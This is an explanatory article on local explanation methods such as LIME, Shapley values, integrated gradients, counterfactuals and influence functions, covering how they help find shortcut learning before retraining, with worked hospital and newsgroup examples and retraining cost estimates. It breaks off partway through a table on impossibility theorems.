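# Using explanations of single predictions to find model failures before retraining and to assess effects on users

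## How a single prediction is explained

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, such as rating a patient as high-risk or sending an email to the spam folder. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Most of the standard methods for producing local explanations date from 2016 and 2017, when the most accurate models were already too complicated to read directly. Developers use local explanations to look for the cause of a failure before they retrain a model, and auditors use them to judge how a model's failures affect the people it serves. How useful they are for either purpose depends a good deal on the method and the kind of failure.

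Local explanations are the usual choice for debugging. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 studies that used explanations to help repair language-processing models, and most used local ones. They suggest this is probably because a readable summary of a complex model leaves out the details where many faults lie. Reading local explanations one example at a time is laborious, so choosing which predictions to inspect becomes a task of its own.

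### What a good test score can hide

A supervised model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the model's outputs match known answers, called labels, on a set of examples. A loss function measures the mismatch. Developers usually split their data into one part for fitting the parameters, another for tuning the training settings, and a test set that they hold back until the end. Accuracy on the test set is called held-out accuracy. Retraining means running the search again after changing something, such as the data, the labels or the list of input features.

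Held-out accuracy catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a pattern that holds in both the training and test data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network that tells pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The test pictures come from the same source and follow the same pattern, so the network does very well on them. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and you could not distinguish between them by testing on more pictures from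 that source.

In this example, position is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same definition in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* and give the example of a data set in which every bird appears against a blue sky.

Hospital data contain many such features. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems and tested them on a third. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Different pneumonia rates at the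 two training hospitals partly explain the drop. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time.

To check that the difference in disease rates mattered, the researchers built training sets with a constant overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. A tenfold difference in rates raised the score on held-out data, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. In the natural comparisons they ran, performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in only three of five.

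When a model relies on a shortcut, a developer who compares only held-out accuracy can choose the worse of two models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The word "Posting", part of the message header, occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They trained a second version on data with many of these accidental clues removed. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

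Recent papers on medical imaging still report models that rely on shortcuts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and 0.770 on those without one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) starts from this result. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites studies in which diagnostic models used the hospital where an X-ray was taken or the make of an MRI scanner.

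### A risk score to explain

An invented example small enough for hand calculation shows what each method computes. Suppose a hospital model scores the risk that a patient will deteriorate:

$$f(x) = 0.5 \times \text{prior admissions} + 0.8 \times \text{portable scanner} + 0.1 \times \text{age in decades}$$

The scanner feature is 1 if staff took the patient's X-ray with a portable machine and 0 otherwise. Across all patients, the averages are 1 prior admission, 0.25 for the scanner feature (a quarter of patients had portable scans) and 6 decades of age, which gives an average score of 1.3. One 70-year-old patient with one prior admission and a portable scan has a score of 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.0.

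Decision-makers, here the doctors and nurses, are those who act on such a score. Affected people, here the patients, are those the decision is about. The two groups want different things from an explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and headache, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then weigh the prediction against medical knowledge. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help the affected person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what would have to change for a better result next time.

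### Local surrogates and Shapley values

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, replaces a complex model with a simple one that only has to be right in the neighbourhood of one input. Such a stand-in is a local surrogate. LIME needs no access to the inside of the model and proceeds as follows:

1. Describe the input as a row of on/off switches for parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
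2. Turn off random sets of switches, typically thousands of times, and record the model's output for each altered input.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Pick the *K* most useful switches with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear model to those *K*.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, for a model $f$ and an input $x$, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that solves

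$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z'$ is a setting of the switches and $z$ is the corresponding altered input. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ grows, at a rate that the width $\sigma$ controls, and $\Omega$ rules out any surrogate with more than *K* terms. The chosen surrogate therefore matches the model's outputs as closely as possible, especially on inputs close to this one, while staying short enough to read.

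If "off" means setting a feature to its average, then LIME with *K* = 3 recovers the risk score exactly, as 1.3 plus 0 for admissions, 0.6 for the scanner and 0.1 for age. With *K* = 1 it would keep only the scanner. LIME can rarely match a real model exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear surrogate may fit badly where the model curves sharply even close to the input, and that switching image patches on and off cannot express some reasons for a prediction. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, not to any particular patch.

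Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to features under the name SHAP. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $f_x(S)$ for the score one would expect knowing only this patient's values for the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

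$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Reveal the patient's values one at a time, starting from the average score, and note how far the expected score moves when feature $i$ is revealed. Then average that movement over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference, and the whole sum collapses to the weight times the gap between the patient's value and the average:

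| Feature | Weight | This patient | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Portable scanner | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| Age in decades | 0.1 | 7 | 6 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The three values sum to 0.7, which is exactly the gap between this patient's score of 2.0 and the average of 1.3. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that add up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other requirements: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values under one particular choice of weights and no penalty. Computing the values exactly becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of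 feature subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

A local explanation can show zero for a feature that strongly affects the model's predictions overall. Prior admissions contribute zero here because this patient has an average number of them. Someone with three admissions would get 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, more than the scanner ever contributes.

The scanner accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7 points, and since scanners don't cause illness, a developer should suspect a shortcut. This does not prove that the model is wrong. Staff use portable machines for patients who are too sick to travel to the radiology department, so the scanner feature may reflect a severity of illness that age and admissions miss. That information is useful for forecasting deterioration within this hospital, but it is fragile. If the hospital started scanning everyone at the bedside, the average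 score would rise by 0.6 even if nobody's health had changed. If the task were instead to find disease in the image itself, giving the scanner this much weight would be a fault. The Shapley values are identical in both cases, so a developer needs to know how the hospital uses its scanners and what the score is for to tell the cases apart.

The features are also not independent if portable scans go mostly to older patients with more admissions. Learning that a patient had a portable scan then changes their expected age and number of admissions, so the order in which the features are revealed matters and the simple product no longer gives the right answer.

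### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network's predictions can be explained with less computation by using gradients. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output $f$ changes as the input feature $x_i$ changes slightly. The software that trains a network already computes gradients, so one extra pass gives a value for every pixel of an image, and developers then draw these values as a heat map.

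However, you can't tell much from a slope about how the output reached its value. In the risk score, the slopes are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 for every patient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates a worse failure with a one-variable function that rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the output is 1, entirely because of $x$, but the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the only input no credit. Trained networks also flatten out in this way.

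Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output. The contributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

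Integrated gradients give different attributions depending on the chosen baseline. With the average patient as the baseline, the attributions for the risk score are the same as before: 0, 0.6 and 0.1. With all features set to zero, they are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, so age rises from 0.1 to nearly the same value as the scanner. Both results are correct, but the second compares the patient with a newborn who has never been in hospital and did not have a portable scan. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture.

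Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. One example is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input. Shapley values split it equally, because the output changes only once both numbers have moved from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients were the only method of their class to treat interchangeable features alike, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of conditions that do single out the method. Such conditions show which formula follows from which requirements, but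 they don't establish whether the resulting scores can reveal a given fault, and mathematical results on that question are more discouraging.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation does without scores. It names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard illustration, from Wachter and colleagues, is a person with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find such a change for an input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

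$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The squared term penalises a candidate $x'$ whose output misses the target, and $d$ penalises distance from the real input. The procedure raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. Dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, puts features with different spreads on a common scale, and using absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few features.

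Suppose the hospital flags every score of 1.4 or more. Changing the patient's scanner feature to 0 lowers the score to 1.2 and removes the flag. Removing the prior admission leaves the score at 1.5, which is still flagged, and changing age alone would remove the flag only if the patient were under ten years old. The scanner change is therefore the obvious counterfactual. It is an excellent clue for a developer but useless as advice to the patient, because asking for a different machine would change the score but not the illness.

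The distance function can fail even in this small example. Only a quarter of patients have a portable scan, so that feature's median and median absolute deviation are both 0, and the formula divides by zero. Someone has to set that weight by hand. Wachter and colleagues had a related problem with a network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simpler distance function, the search returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4. After they forced the variable to be 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the score depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different output.

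The smallest change to an image that flips a model's output is often a speckle too faint for people to see, so it doesn't help them understand the prediction. Useful counterfactuals for X-rays therefore require a second model that generates realistic images. *RoentMod* (2025) describes one that edits real chest X-rays, and uses the edited images to test diagnostic models for shortcuts.

### Influence functions

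All the methods so far take the trained model as given and look at its input. Training-data attribution goes further back and estimates which training examples most affected an output. The direct way is to delete an example, retrain, and see what happens to the prediction, which is hopelessly expensive if one has to do it for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a shortcut of the respectable kind from statistics. They estimate the effect of giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight on the loss $L$ at a test case $z_{\text{test}}$:

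$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, the training-loss gradient, gives the direction in which $z$ alone would move the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$. The inverse of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, converts this into the actual movement, which is small in directions where the loss on the other examples rises steeply. The test-loss gradient then converts the movement into a change in the test loss. A negative result means that more weight on $z$ would reduce the test loss, so $z$ is helpful. Removing $z$ from $n$ training examples changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal I/n$.

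A very simple model learns a single number from the training values 1, 2 and 6 by minimising half the squared error. That number is their average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 4, the test-loss gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, and for the training value 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The influence is −(−1)(−3) = −3, so the 6 is helpful, and the formula predicts that deleting it will raise the test loss by 1. The true rise is about 2.6. The formula gets the sign right but underestimates the size because it assumes a slight change of weight, and removing one of three examples is a large change. The approximation is more likely to be accurate in large data sets.

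Influence functions also assume that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks violate these assumptions, but when Koh and Liang tested the method on a small image network that had not finished converging, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

In their hospital example, they trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children in the training set ranked highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential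 example. The sign convention for these scores differs between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

### Faithfulness

Researchers attribute a model's output to input features, training examples, or components inside the network. Attribution to components matters most for language models. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that all three lines of work rest on the same few techniques: changing something and observing the output, following gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. Eight well-known feature-attribution methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, are local approximations that differ only in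 what counts as nearby and how they measure error. This helps explain why two methods can disagree about the same prediction. A method that relies on random sampling can also give different results from one run to the next.

Which explanation to believe depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the odd-looking explanations would warn them of errors, but every explanation would be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell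 whether an explanation matched the model's computation would not need the explanation.

One alternative is to erase the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Another is to try the method on a model whose workings are known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with classifiers restricted to at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features those classifiers used. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation simplifies, so they propose measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. The scanner example is an easy case because its model is a three-term sum, which the Shapley values describe exactly. A developer still has to find out why those patients had portable scans.

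## From a suspicious prediction to a decision about retraining

When an explanation credits a portable scanner with most of a patient's excess risk, the developer has a suspicion, but not yet a reason to retrain. For the hospital model, the steps from one to the other would be:

1. Choose patients whose scores to explain, for example some that the model misjudged and a varied sample of the rest.
2. Explain those scores and note which features keep coming up.
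3. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "the model overestimates the risk of patients who had a portable scan for reasons other than severe illness".
4. Test it. Switch the scanner feature from 1 to 0 and see how far the score moves. Then collect data from a ward that scans everyone at the bedside, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients.
5. Estimate the harm, meaning how many extra errors the fault causes and what they cost.
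6. Choose a remedy, which may be something cheaper than retraining.
7. Check the changed model on data that lack the shortcut, and count the errors it adds as well as those it removes.

Both parts of step 4 are necessary. Switching the feature lowers the score by 0.8 whatever the reason for the scan, so switching it shows only that the model uses the feature. To find out whether relying on the feature causes errors, the developer also needs outcomes for patients whose type of scan carries no information about their health.

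Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a shorter loop in which people inspect explanations and give feedback, and the developer uses it to update the model. Developers can inspect the explanations themselves or ask others to do it. For example, few developers can judge an explanation of a medical prediction, so they may ask doctors.

### Choosing the cases

A model that relies on a shortcut usually gives the right answer for a bad reason, so someone who reads only its mistakes, the obvious cases to explain, will miss most of the predictions that depend on the shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the newsgroups data without noticing the serious problems in the data.

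Their own method, submodular pick, selects a few explanations that differ from each other and together cover the features the model uses most. It starts from a table $W$ with a row for each case and a column for each feature, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the LIME explanation of case $i$. For text, the importance of a feature is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The coverage of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

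$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,W_{ij}>0 \text{ for some } i\in V\,\bigr]\;I_j$$

The algorithm adds whichever case raises the coverage most, and repeats this until it reaches the number of explanations that a person is willing to read. Here is an invented example with four posts, in which every weight is 0 or 1:

| | Posting | Host | Re | church | faith | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
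| Post 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Post 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Post 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Post 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | |

Post 2 comes first. Posts 1 and 3 would then add nothing, because post 2 already covers all their words. The next choice is therefore post 4, even though it has the lowest coverage on its own.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. But coverage is submodular, meaning that a case never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set inside it. The greedy choice therefore reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

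The main drawback is that LIME has to explain every candidate prediction before the algorithm can choose which to show. In 2016 this took under three seconds per prediction for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes per image for a large neural network, so 1,000 images would take about a week. Ribeiro and colleagues also left a version of the algorithm for images to later work, because a patch in one photograph does not correspond to a particular patch in another. A shortcut that affects few cases gets a low importance, so the algorithm may never show it.

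### Hypotheses that can fail

A developer who reads enough explanations will find a pattern in them, whether or not it is real. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to diagnose and repair other models, and requires them to write down each hypothesis before testing it, including the supposed cause, the cases it affects, the direction and minimum size of the effect, and the test they will use. In a run on questions about charts, the agents submitted nine signals to a statistical screen, and only one passed after correction for multiple tests. This safeguard is incomplete because the agents tested hypotheses on the same cases that had suggested them, as separate samples would have been too small. They kept unseen cases for the final check of the repair.

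According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a debugging claim about the inside of a network needs a stable cause, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for failure. Current methods often can't meet these conditions because several internal features may seem to influence the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to identify the true cause.

Fixing one prediction is also a weak test. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners to debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The participants saw which internal components had contributed to a wrong prediction and could then turn those components up or down. All eight corrected the predictions, but one did so by trial and error, without noticing that writing on the picture had misled the model. Three participants pointed out that a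 correction for one image might not work on others.

### The newsgroups classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues' test of a classifier for posts about atheism and Christianity is a small example of the whole procedure. The explanations gave high weights to the newsgroup header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". If the classifier depends on such words, it should do badly on writing without those headers. To check this, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier got only 57.3% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing.

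This classifier would still be the better choice for sorting more posts from the same newsgroups, because the headers help there. The version trained on cleaned data gains 11.7 points on the web pages but loses 5.4 on held-out posts, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 32% of the documents it classifies resemble the web pages.

To see whether explanations help people choose between the classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each looked at six posts, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Each condition had 100 workers. With LIME explanations and submodular pick, 89% chose the cleaned version. Workers did worse when the posts were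 selected at random or when the explanations came from a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment does not measure how well people would have chosen without them.

In another experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten people each read explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each person's words from the data and retrained, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds leading to any one of the final classifiers took just under 11 minutes of human work.

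Average accuracy on the web pages rose with every round, even though the workers did not know the pages existed. Paths that used submodular pick removed 200 words on average and ended with a more accurate classifier than paths that used randomly chosen posts, which removed an average of 157. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove, since 174 of the 200 were each selected by at least half of them.

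*FIND* (2020) contains a similar experiment with a neural network that had 30 internal features. For each feature, crowd workers saw a global explanation, which was a word cloud made from the training phrases that activated it, and said which class the phrases suggested. The researchers switched off the features where the majority disagreed with the network's use of them, about 14 of the 30, and then fine-tuned the final layer. The network's macro F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages.

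These results come from an unusually easy case. "Posting" is obviously not evidence of atheism, and the data set's problems are now well known. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the popular Python library scikit-learn, includes a warning that classifiers easily overfit to the headers, and the library has an option to strip headers, signatures and quoted replies. Even without headers, Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier picked up the names of people who posted a lot. Five of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey used this data set, so the early evidence for repairing language models with explanations depends heavily on it.

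### Matching the remedy to the fault

Finding a fault is not enough to know how to fix it. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) concludes that the usual explanation methods provide no direct way to correct an error. The remedy depends on the source of the fault, which Adebayo and colleagues say can be the training data, the model, or the input at test time. The table adds ways to confirm and fix each fault.

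| Source | Fault | How to confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A shortcut, such as a header word or a patient number that predicts the diagnosis | Change the feature, and test on data without the pattern | Remove the feature or collect data that break the pattern, then retrain |
| Training data | Wrong labels | Ask experts to check the most influential training examples | Correct the labels and retrain |
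| Training data | Too few examples of some group | Compare error rates between groups | Collect more examples and retrain; restrict use in the meantime |
| Model | A software bug that resets some parameters | Compare the parameters with a saved copy | Restore the copy |
| Model | An internal component that causes wrong outputs | Switch it off and run many cases | Edit the model, or retrain |
| Test-time input | Different image processing from that used in training | Run the same image through both versions | Correct the processing |
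| Test-time input | A kind of case that the training data lack | Compare new inputs with the training data | Send these cases to a person; retrain if they will keep coming |

Any of these faults may also be too minor to justify a repair, in which case the developer can leave the model unchanged and monitor the error rate.

Removing a feature works best when the shortcut is a separate item, such as a word. In the pneumonia study, a network could recognise the hospital from the X-ray almost every time, but there was no single column to delete. A developer would then need training data in which the hospital no longer predicts the disease. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) lists another option, retraining with a penalty based on people's corrections to the explanations. Removing the scanner feature from the hospital model would also discard whatever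 it correctly indicates about severity.

For large language models, retraining usually comes last. EvalRx first changes the prompt, then adds steps or tools around the model, then adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. Fine-tuning comes after these and requires a person's approval. On the chart questions, an extra step in which the model transcribed and zoomed in on the chart raised accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7% without changing any parameters.

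A repair can also work when tests don't confirm the diagnosis. On a set of audio questions, the agents' tests refuted one hypothesis and left two others undecided. The agents still tried a repair based on those two, and accuracy rose from 43.0% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues have not yet compared their procedure with a direct search for repairs on the same budget, so they can't say how much the diagnosis contributes.

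### Whether retraining is worth it

The following figures are invented for illustration. A model handles 10,000 cases a month, and 8% of them lack the shortcut. Its error rate is 35% on those and 6% on the rest. The fault therefore causes

$$10{,}000 \times 0.08 \times (0.35-0.06) = 232$$

extra errors a month. The overall error rate is 8.3% instead of 6%, which might not alarm anyone. But the difference between 35% and 6% is large enough to show up in a small sample. With 50 labelled cases that lack the shortcut, the margin of error around 35% is about 13 percentage points.

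Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, give a formula for comparing errors with the cost of retraining. If a retraining costs $c$, an error costs $e$, and the model makes $N$ predictions in each period, the total cost over $T$ periods is

$$eN\Bigl(\alpha \times \text{number of retrainings} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{error rate in period } t\Bigr), \qquad \alpha=\frac{c}{eN}$$

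The cost of retraining includes computing and the staff time to collect data and deploy the model. Suppose it totals £30,000 and an average error costs £50. Then $\alpha$ is 0.06, so one retraining costs as much as six extra percentage points of error for a month. The fault raises each month's error rate by 2.3 points, so a retraining that removed it completely would pay for itself in about 2.6 months.

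That assumes retraining doesn't make the model worse on other cases. If the new model's error rate rises by one point on the other 9,200 cases, it makes 92 new errors a month, and the payback time grows to 4.3 months. If the rise exceeds about 2.5 points, the new model makes more errors than the old one. The cleaned newsgroups classifier lost 5.4 points on familiar data, so a loss of this size is quite possible.

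The share of cases without the shortcut can also change. If it rose from 8% to 30%, the fault would cause 870 extra errors a month. Using one average cost for every error is also crude, because a missed deterioration usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

Much of the research on when to retrain is about models that become outdated as the world changes. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares the cost of keeping an old model with the cost of retraining, and treats a newly trained model as having no staleness cost. Retraining doesn't remove a shortcut in the same way, because if new data from the same hospital contain the same pattern, the new model will probably learn it too.

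### Counting the new errors

A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied these losses, called negative flips, in successive versions of open language models. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. In each of five such updates, the old version solved between 121 and 296 problems from one set of programming exercises, and the new version failed 17 to 40 of those. These updates changed much more than a targeted repair would, so a repair may cause fewer flips. A developer can only find out by running both models on the same cases.

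Liu and colleagues report that their chart repair fixed 45 cases and broke six, a repair for sorting words fixed 22 and broke five, and the audio repair fixed 30 and broke eight.

The check should also measure the specific harm that prompted the repair. *FIND* describes an attempt to reduce gender bias in a detector of abusive language, in which switching off the features that crowd workers rejected made the bias worse. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women or girls. When one annotator switched off every feature that involved gender words, three of the four bias measures improved and the fourth hardly changed, but macro F1 on the original data fell by about 4%.

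### Diagnostic tools with a stated target

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanation methods should be treated as diagnostic tools, each with a specific, clearly defined use. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone but not an irregular heartbeat, and nobody expects it to give a general understanding of the patient. Similarly, "debugging" is too broad a goal for an explanation method. A better goal is to find out whether an object detector reports a tennis racket because there is a tennis player in the image. To test a method, a researcher can train some models on data where players and rackets are linked and others on data where they aren't, then check whether the explanations distinguish the two groups. A method can describe a model faithfully and still fail this test if its users can't spot the fault.

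Developers often turn to explanations because they don't know what is wrong with a model. A method that has passed the tennis test may still miss another kind of shortcut, and developers can't test for a fault they haven't thought of. Stating which faults a method is meant to find makes the evidence for it clearer, but doesn't guarantee that a search will find every fault.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines debugging as a decision problem. The developer sees the data, the predictions and the explanations, chooses a revised model, and receives a payoff equal to that model's accuracy on a test set. This makes an explanation's usefulness measurable, but the result depends on the test set. If the test set were held-out newsgroups posts, an explanation that led the developer to clean the data would count as harmful, because accuracy on those posts fell after the cleaning.

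Developers don't always need an explanation method. If they already suspect a particular feature and the dataset records it, they can tabulate error rates by subgroup. This is faster and supplies the numbers for the cost calculation, which feature attributions do not. The chest-drain result came from such a comparison.

Such a table is less helpful when nobody has recorded the feature, or when there are too many candidate features. A standard word list for the newsgroups data has more than 30,000 entries, and testing each one at the usual 5% level would flag about 1,500 by chance. Exceptions to the shortcut may also be too rare to give a reliable error rate. Only about two in every thousand training posts contained "Posting" and were about Christianity, but a single LIME explanation can show "Posting" at the top of its list of words.

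## What mathematical results say attributions can reveal

A developer who sees "Posting" at the top of an explanation usually infers something about other inputs, such as that the classifier would be less likely to predict "atheism" if the word were missing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be no better than guesses when the explanation comes from SHAP or integrated gradients.

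### One attribution, three different models

The theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. Complete attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at a baseline or on average. With linear attributions, the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. The theorem also assumes a class of possible models rich enough that a model's behaviour near one input hardly restricts its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

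Suppose a risk score includes a blood test with grades from 0 to 4, each equally common, and a patient has grade 3. Here are three invented models, with the points each gives for every grade:

| Model | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 (the patient) | Grade 4 | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

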